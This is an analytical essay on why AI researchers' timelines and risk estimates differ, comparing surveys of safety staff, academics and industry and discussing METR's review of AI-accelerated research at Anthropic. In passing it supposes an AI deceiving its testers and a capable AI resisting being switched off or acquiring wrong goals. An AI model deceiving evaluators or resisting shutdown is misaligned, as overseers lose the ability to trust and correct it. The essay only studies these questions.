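# Why machine learning researchers disagree about AI risk: exposure, selection and incentives

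## The groups, their disagreement and three explanations for it

Machine learning researchers disagree about how soon AI will match people at most cognitive work, and about how likely it is to do catastrophic harm. Their views often seem to vary with their employer. In the popular version, summarised in a Gizmodo headline, the big technology companies think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is within reach, but the average expert disagrees. Surveys support only part of that story. To the extent that the gap is real, there are three competing explanations. People who build large models may have learned something that others have not. People who already expected powerful AI may have chosen to build it. Or salaries, grants and reputation may favour some opinions over others.

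### Who the groups are

Much of the confusion comes from lumping together people in quite different jobs as "insiders" or "experts". At least five groups are relevant to the disagreement.

- Capabilities staff work at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their main job is to make AI systems more powerful or useful.
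- Safety staff work at the same labs. Their main job is to make AI systems safe or to study their dangers.
- Safety researchers outside the labs do similar work at non-profit organisations, universities and government institutes.
- Other industry engineers apply machine learning at companies that train no frontier models. Someone who improves fraud detection at a bank belongs here.
- Academics publish and teach at universities. Few can afford to train a large model: *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of changing norms in AI research, describes a large "compute divide" between universities and companies.

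The groups are not clearly separated. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. After a merger like that, an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as either safety or research staff.

People also move between the groups, and many go from universities to companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites an estimate that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* reports a model built on nearly seven million papers, in which top-cited researchers about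 five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Comparing professors with lab staff therefore partly means comparing people who stayed with people who left, who already differed before anyone changed jobs.

Staff also move between the labs. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. OpenAI had kept 67% of the people it hired in the previous two years, and Anthropic had kept 80%. Fortune (2026) published data from the firm Zeki showing that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. A lab that hires so many more people than it loses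 changes mainly through its new staff, who arrive with opinions they formed elsewhere.

### Timelines and risk estimates

The phrase "worried about AI" can refer to a person's timeline or to their risk estimate. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a catastrophe of some stated size. A person can expect AGI in three years and think it safe, or expect it in the 2060s and think it will probably go very badly.

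Timelines depend heavily on how the milestone is defined, so two people who agree about every future model could still name different years. The labs use different definitions, which *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's definition is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's account mentions matching human performance at all tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", which by his test arrives once an AI could get hired for and do half of all jobs, weighted by money, without the employer noticing that it was an AI.

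An older survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), shows how loosely timelines and risk estimates can be linked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year they saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked respondents to assume that such AI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (existential catastrophe).

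| Group | Median year for a 50% chance | Extremely good (mean) | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 2040 | 28% | 24% | 72 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 17% | 18% | 43 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 31% | 6% | 26 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 2050 | 20% | 8% | 29 |

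The philosophers and the most cited authors differed by two years on timing, but the philosophers gave catastrophe more than twice the probability. The AGI attendees gave the earliest date and the highest probability of catastrophe, but they also thought an extremely good outcome was more likely than the most cited authors did. The attendees put 52% of their probability on these two extremes combined, compared with 28% for the most cited authors, so "optimist" and "pessimist" are both poor labels for them.

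The numbers are rough. Only 29% of the most cited authors answered, compared with 65% of the AGI attendees, who had been to conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted and knew who was asking. Several people belonged to more than one group, and the survey counted their answers in each. Later, much larger surveys have kept timing and outcomes separate. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions about the pace and impacts of AI that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023.

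Some lab staff are worried about AI risk too. On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over concern that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the public attention that followed, which grew when chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown.

### Grace's question

In May 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Katja Grace of the forecasting project AI Impacts published *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* The paper compared people who worked directly on human-level AI (AGI researchers), then a small subfield, with other AI researchers. In predictions made since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than the median AI researcher did. About 85% of the AGI researchers expected it sooner than the median AI researcher.

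She used a collection of public predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. An early analysis of the collection, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), drew on 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. It concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would have left little difference between the groups to explain. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

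For the 2015 comparison, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, which left 65 entries. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the staff read each statement as a claim about the year from which AI was more likely than not to exist. The median predicted year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

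These figures are fairly weak evidence. There were 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers, so the 85% amounts to about eleven people. A collaborator sorted them into groups using his knowledge of the field and some Googling, and he probably already knew some of their predicted dates. The statements also span at least twelve years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier. A recount that Armstrong added to Grace's 2016 post helps a little with this timing problem, because he counted years ahead from each prediction rather than calendar dates. He found that 54% of AGI researchers placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of AI researchers, but he called the data "incredibly sparse".

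Another problem with public statements is that people choose whether to make them. Someone who expects nothing dramatic for a century has little reason to announce it. When AI Impacts compared the statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, with a difference on the order of a decade. The gap between the groups also appears in surveys, but its size varies. It is ten years in Müller and Bostrom's medians and 31 years in a set of interviews by Alexander Kruel, some of which are also in the MIRI data. The direction of the gap looks fairly secure, but the figure of 18 years does not.

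Grace offered three reasons why AGI researchers might expect AI sooner. They might be too optimistic about their own project, as people commonly are about how long their plans will take (the planning fallacy). They might have expertise and be close enough to the work to see developments that had not yet reached others. Or selection might explain the difference, since researchers who think human-level AI is near have more reason to enter the subfield. She found it hard to imagine that selection played no part.

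She then asked whether she could distinguish the reasons by the shapes of the two distributions. Over-optimism might shrink every estimate by the same fraction, turning 10 years into 5 and 120 into 60. Selection should make the AGI researchers' distribution look like the early part of the AI researchers' distribution, with the late dates missing. Expertise might produce a narrower range of dates, or leave some dates that no expert predicts.

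In practice these patterns look much alike. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap between the groups grew from about five years among people predicting the earliest dates to about sixty among those predicting the latest. Proportional shrinking would produce that. So would the absence of people with very late dates, who might never have joined or might have changed their minds after joining and learning more. Grace concluded that she could not infer much from the curves. A bigger sample of the same kind would not have helped, because opinions collected at a single time do not show how people came to hold them.

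### The three explanations

The later debate about frontier labs needs slightly different categories from Grace's. The exposure explanation is that evidence or arguments people encountered on the job changed their beliefs. It is broader than expertise because it includes being persuaded by bad arguments, as when colleagues talk a newcomer into a mistake. The selection explanation is that people who already held the beliefs were more likely to enter the job, be hired or stay. The incentive explanation is that pay, equity, funding or status shapes what people believe or say.

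Suppose a researcher named Mara works at a frontier lab and says in a survey that she expects AGI in three years. Any of these explanations could account for her answer.

| Explanation | Her timeline before the job | What she believes now | What she says now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 25 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Selection | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Incentives acting on belief | 25 years | 3 years | 3 years |
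| Incentives acting on speech | 12 years | 12 years | 3 years |

If exposure explains Mara's view, she joined for the engineering, watched each new model do tasks she had thought were decades away, and changed her mind. If selection explains it, she already expected AGI soon as a student, applied for that reason, and has learned nothing on the job that changed when she expects it. Selection also happens when people leave. When someone like Coxon resigns over extinction risk, the average risk estimate among the remaining staff can fall even though nobody has changed their mind.

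Incentives need two rows because they can change what a researcher believes or only what she says. In the first case, Mara owns shares that will be worth far more if AGI comes soon, and she enjoys thinking that her work is historic. Without noticing it, she examines sceptical arguments harder than hopeful ones, so the belief she honestly reports is biased. In the second, she still believes AGI is 12 years away but says three because her managers, investors or friends expect that answer. Anonymity would help only in the second case.

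Outsiders also have incentives, which may push the other way. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide that anticipates much of Grace's post, reports a remark by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that his colleagues, wary of past failed predictions, try hard to stay respectable. That could lead academics to give longer timelines in public than they do in private. A safety researcher whose grants depend on the danger being serious also has a stake in risk estimates.

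The planning fallacy, Grace's first candidate, doesn't fit neatly under any of the three explanations. Incentives explain the error if Mara underestimates the work ahead because she wants the project to succeed and her standing depends on it. But she may just forget how often software runs late, which has nothing to do with money or status. Her timeline would still shorten after she joined, and anyone who compared her answers from before and after could mistake the error for something she had learned.

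All three explanations can be true at once, even of one person. Mara may have joined because she half expected AGI, become surer as she watched the models improve, and rounded her date down when talking to others. The useful question is how much each process contributes to the gap between groups. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the selection effect is probably no larger than the gap itself, roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, because most of the other plausible causes would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier. But it grants that expertise could make dates either earlier or later. Suppose selection brought in people whose dates were 25 years earlier than average, and working on the problem then taught them how hard it was and made their dates 7 years later. The gap would be 18 years, smaller than the 25-year selection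 effect.

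## What surveys show about each group's timelines and risk estimates

Grace's 2015 comparison used public statements by 29 people. Later surveys are larger, and researchers questioned the respondents directly. They found a wide gap between people who work on AI safety and other researchers, but little or no gap between AI company employees and academics. However, few respondents are known to have worked at frontier labs, so these surveys provide little evidence about what the people who build the largest models believe.

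### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of expert groups. The panel, known as LEAP, has answered forecasting questions roughly every month since June 2025. Its first three surveys drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. LEAP also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

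Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Murphy and colleagues grouped people by their current employer, so a well-cited academic who had moved to a lab counted as industry. Forty-one of the 76 computer scientists were professors.

The team then compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast where one direction clearly meant more AI progress, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Murphy and colleagues consider this similar to what chance would produce, and write that it raises questions about the popular belief that AI company employees expect faster progress and economists expect slower progress.

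Chance alone would give about 20 significant results, and the 32 found may not reflect real differences because the comparisons overlap heavily. The same people answered many of the questions, and someone who expects fast progress in one area will often expect it in others. A few unusual panelists could produce a cluster of significant results.

A more serious worry, which Murphy and colleagues also raise, is that groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal a real difference. Another comparison within LEAP partly eases this worry. Experts as a whole differed significantly from the 60 superforecasters on about 30% of forecasts, and usually expected more progress. For example, the median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. This comparison was somewhat better at detecting differences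 because it used all the experts, but the small number of superforecasters limited the advantage. If company employees had differed from economists as much as experts differed from superforecasters, the team would probably have found more than 32 significant results.

Experts disagree a great deal, but their type of job explains little of the disagreement. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. A separate study by Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US economic growth of 2.5%.

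The main limitation for the debate about frontier labs is that only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 expected faster progress than everyone else in the industry group, they would raise the group's median only to a level that about a third of the other 56 members exceeded. A comparison of industry with academia could therefore understate or hide a large difference between frontier labs and universities.

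Staff at the labs that train the most computationally demanding models were also less willing to take part, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave lab staff's answers extra weight when calculating the panel's overall forecasts. This corrects for the low response only if the lab staff who answered think like those who didn't. The tests for differences between groups used unweighted answers.

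### LEAP's 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the AGI forecasts that the institute's LEAP panel made in April and May 2026. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as human labour.

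The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the probability conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). On the medians above, that happens in the late 2050s.

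The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the May and June 2026 survey that produced the panel's risk estimates. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then.

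| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither row is an overall risk estimate, which also depends on how likely each kind of progress is. Two experts could agree on every number in the table and still differ on the total risk because one thinks rapid progress is more likely. A group with shorter timelines may have higher risk estimates for that reason alone. The AGI and catastrophe medians both combine the four expert groups, so there is no separate figure for company employees.

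### Safety researchers compared with academics and industry

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares safety researchers with other AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded (about 10%). They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements, with the wording shortened.

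| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
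| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers responded differently from the other two groups to most of these statements, while academics and industry respondents gave similar answers. Industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and slightly less likely to call AGI too distant to worry about. These differences are tiny, but they fit the popular picture of company staff who expect AGI soon and aren't very worried about it.

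The groups are also very small. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers and 16.3% worked in industry, which would be about 10 and 18 people out of 111. The averages probably rest on even fewer, since only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14, which is consistent with seven safety researchers and 14 industry respondents rating the statements. With groups this small, a 0.3-point difference between industry and academia could easily be chance, but the 1.7-point difference between safety researchers and academics is much too large to be explained that way.

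Most of the safety researchers had taken part in one programme, the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They may share views that are less common among safety researchers elsewhere, including those at frontier labs. The survey gives no timelines, because Field asked when people thought we *should* build AGI, not when they expected it.

Field also asked how well people knew various concepts, and found large differences. About 63% of all respondents, and 70% of academics, had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Even the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, was unfamiliar to 33%. Safety researchers knew less than the others about some machine learning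 concepts, such as Markov random fields.

People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those less familiar. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

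Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers learn its vocabulary as part of their job. Reading a short passage during the survey did not clearly change respondents' opinions.

### Safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety work, surveyed the people due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

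Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. People with shorter timelines tended to have higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.25).

The 25% is not an estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone, because "disempowerment" can also include outcomes in which humans survive. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

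Critics objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they held particular views. They argued that the results mostly amplified voices that were already influential and left out much of the thinking about AI safety. They also complained that attendees had received memos by prominent figures before the survey. One organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would select for certain beliefs, but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The organisers had themselves warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated work.

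The survey shows what a group of influential people in AI safety believe, but not how far a typical safety researcher at a lab or university would agree. An earlier forecasting study, from 2022, produced much lower estimates, partly because they covered only extinction. Grace and colleagues report that 15 specialists in existential risk in that study gave a median of 4.75% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3% and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The error ranges for the specialists and the AI experts overlapped heavily, so the study is weak evidence of a gap between those two groups.

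### Academia and industry in the 2023 survey of AI authors

Grace and colleagues have far more data on AI researchers in general. In October 2023, they surveyed people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that such AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Questions specifically about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment produced medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

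Respondents in industry and academia gave almost the same risk estimates. The median in both groups was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment and 5% for extremely bad effects. The median for extremely good effects was slightly higher in industry (12.75%) than in academia (10%). These results make it hard to argue that industry researchers as a whole dismiss the danger.

Other characteristics mattered more than employer. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else. People who had thought a lot about extinction risk gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. As with Field's results on familiarity, thinking about the risk may have made people more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

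This survey provides little evidence about frontier labs. It counted industry as a single category, so an engineer at OpenAI and a researcher at a bank would have gone into the same group. Industry researchers were also less likely to respond. In random samples, Grace and colleagues found that they were 61% as common among people who answered as among those who didn't. A lab engineer who had published nothing at the six venues in 2022 could not take part.

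### What company leaders predict

The popular story comes in large part from a few chief executives, who publicly forecast much faster progress than most experts do.

- In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything.
- In the same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
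- In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.
- In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI might be five to ten years away, possibly closer to five.

Murphy and colleagues summarise such forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, and contrast them with the slower progress that their median expert expects. Hassabis's statement points to a later range, 2030–2035, which is close to the dates given by the safety leaders surveyed in 2026. So even among people who expect AGI soon, heads of labs don't always give the earliest dates.

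These forecasts are also a poor guide to what lab staff believe. Like the researchers in Grace's data, a chief executive chooses when to make a prediction and how to phrase it, and usually attaches no probability. Employees might share their leader's timeline, think it absurd, or have joined because of it. LEAP's 20 people from five companies are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

### Why the gaps are hard to measure

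The table shows why the 17-year difference between the safety leaders' 2033 and LEAP's 2050 doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are.

| Respondents | Milestone | Year for a 50% chance | Bad outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
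| Safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of roles, including physical ones | 2033 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, April to June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

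The differences in definition could make the 17-year gap either too small or too large. The safety leaders' milestone includes physical work, and one of them said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, which suggests that the real gap is wider. But LEAP asked about *every* non-physical occupation, and about a commercial product that most panelists would agree was AGI. Those conditions would make anyone's date later, which suggests that the real gap is narrower.

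Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some of the AI authors about automating all *tasks* and a different subset about automating all *occupations*. The two milestones seem nearly the same, but the year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Question format also mattered. People asked to name a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Each of these differences is at least as large as the gap between LEAP and the safety leaders.

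The safety leaders' question closely resembled the one about occupations, which had produced a date of 2116. If only the wording mattered, their answers should have been late too, but they were more than 80 years earlier. Some of that difference comes from the lower bar of 90% of roles, and some from the progress in AI between 2023 and 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five types of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. But these two factors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

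Risk estimates are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 study of members of the public, in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less susceptible to this effect because of their training with numbers. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys means little unless the questions were asked in the same way.

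LEAP had a similar problem. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts were estimating what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. Bouchard explained that this is a predicted vote share. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose an option and someone who is 99% sure of it will both answer "30%". The institute has since corrected the wording in its report.

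Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which left no good option for people who thought AI would stall. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The dispute matters more for comparisons between LEAP's figures and a chief executive's prediction than for LEAP's comparison of expert groups, since all the groups saw the same questions.

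### Which gaps hold up

People who work on AI safety give higher risk estimates than other AI researchers. That gap is well established, but its size is not. It is large in Field's survey, and the safety leaders' median of 25% is well above any estimate from broader groups of researchers. The safety leaders also have shorter timelines than LEAP's experts, and differences in question wording probably don't explain the whole difference. It is less clear whether ordinary safety researchers do too, because Field didn't ask them when they expected AGI.

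A general gap between industry and academic researchers is doubtful, and if there is one, it is probably modest. LEAP found no clear difference in how much progress the two groups expect, and the 2023 survey found almost none in their risk estimates. The small difference Field found could be due to chance.

None of the surveys gives a separate timeline or risk estimate for capabilities staff at frontier labs, or compares them with safety staff at the same companies. The people who train the largest models may well expect AGI much sooner than professors do, as their chief executives' forecasts suggest. But the evidence for that has to come from what individual employees have said and done, and those employees are a much less representative sample than the respondents to any of these surveys.

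## The case that working on large models changes beliefs

According to the exposure explanation, people at frontier labs know things that other researchers don't. Hoskins argued in *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated* (2023) that to judge how AI will develop, researchers need to test the best systems and see how their abilities change with scale. He wrote that most academics had only small models and older public ones, while the labs always had stronger systems that they would not release for months. Senior academics had also formed their sense of the field's pace when neural networks barely worked. Many would never move to a company, because they would lose the freedom to choose and publish their own research, so they would never see the labs' unreleased systems. Some lab employees say that, in their experience, the more people know about the technology, the more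 they worry about its dangers.

Hoskins gives no data, and part of his argument is out of date because anyone can now pay to use a model close to the best that the labs have. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the generally available Fable model is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos, with added safeguards against misuse. Lab staff still see new models before everyone else, and they have internal measurements and some models that the company never releases.

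### Four channels

The job could change a researcher's mind in at least four ways.

Staff at Anthropic watched the 5.2 models solve two open problems in the physics of black holes, and formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, before the public knew the models existed. Seeing surprising abilities like these should mainly lead researchers to expect advanced AI sooner. It would also raise their estimates of risk if the model did something alarming, such as deceiving its testers.

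When a lab trains a series of models with more and more computing power, their average prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Someone who has repeatedly forecast the next point on that curve, and been right, has a reason to trust the forecast for a model ten times larger. This should also affect when they expect AGI to arrive, but even a researcher who trusts the curve completely can still be unsure of the date, because the curve doesn't show which jobs a model with a given error will be able to do.

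People who work with a model for eight hours a day learn what it can do and where it fails. This could shorten or lengthen their timelines for advanced AI, depending on what they notice.

A new employee may hear from colleagues, for the first time, why a capable AI might resist being switched off or why its training might give it the wrong goals. These arguments are about what happens once AI is powerful, so they should mainly change the employee's estimate of the risk.

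Expecting AGI sooner can raise a researcher's risk estimate even if her opinion of how dangerous AGI is hasn't changed. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe. If her probability of AGI within five years rises from 20% to 43%, her probability of a catastrophe from AGI built in that period rises from 2% to 4.3%.

### A worked example

Mara, the lab researcher from the earlier example, and Daniel, a professor, both start out thinking there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years. Mara then sees a private test result that is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't.

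Bayes' rule gives her new probability. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Daniel hasn't seen the result, so he stays at 20%. Both are reasoning correctly. When the lab publishes the result, Daniel also reaches 43% by the same calculation.

The exposure explanation predicts that outsiders will later move toward the views that insiders held earlier. Testing this means comparing outsiders' later views with insiders' earlier ones, because insiders will probably have seen something else by the time outsiders catch up.

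Daniel's move alone wouldn't show that exposure had caused the gap. If selection had caused it, Mara would already have given 43% when she applied for the job, and she would have seen nothing special. The published result would still move Daniel from 20% to 43%, but it would also be new to Mara and would move her from 43% to 69% (odds of 9 to 4).

| | At the start | Just before publication | Just after publication |
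|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, in both cases | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Mara, if exposure caused the gap | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| Mara, if selection caused the gap | 43% | 43% | 69% |

The cases differ in whether Mara changes views when the result comes out. If exposure caused the gap, publication closes it, but if selection did, both of them change their views and the gap remains. The finding that every type of forecaster has shortened its timelines in recent years fits either case.

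Private evidence can also lengthen timelines. Suppose the result had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI was near and a 20% chance if it wasn't, the same three-to-one ratio. Someone who runs the test and *doesn't* get the result should lower their probability that AGI is near from 20% to about 11%. The average probability across both outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, stays at exactly 20%. So access to private evidence can explain why insiders would expect AGI sooner only if the evidence turned out better than they expected.

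Daniel also does not have to wait for publication. If he knows that labs are usually some months ahead of what they publish and that progress follows a steady trend, he can assume that their unreleased models follow it too. He will be wrong only to the extent that those models depart from the trend.

### What the private evidence contains

The clearest look at this kind of evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

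It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when the team included models from other labs.

Most of the supporting evidence is still private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A professor who reads the published version can learn METR's conclusion but not check most of the reasons for it.

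In this case too, the private record was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research a lot, but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a doubling and added that more than a doubling seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

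After seeing the private data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This kind of evidence is much more relevant to how fast AI is improving than to whether it will do harm.

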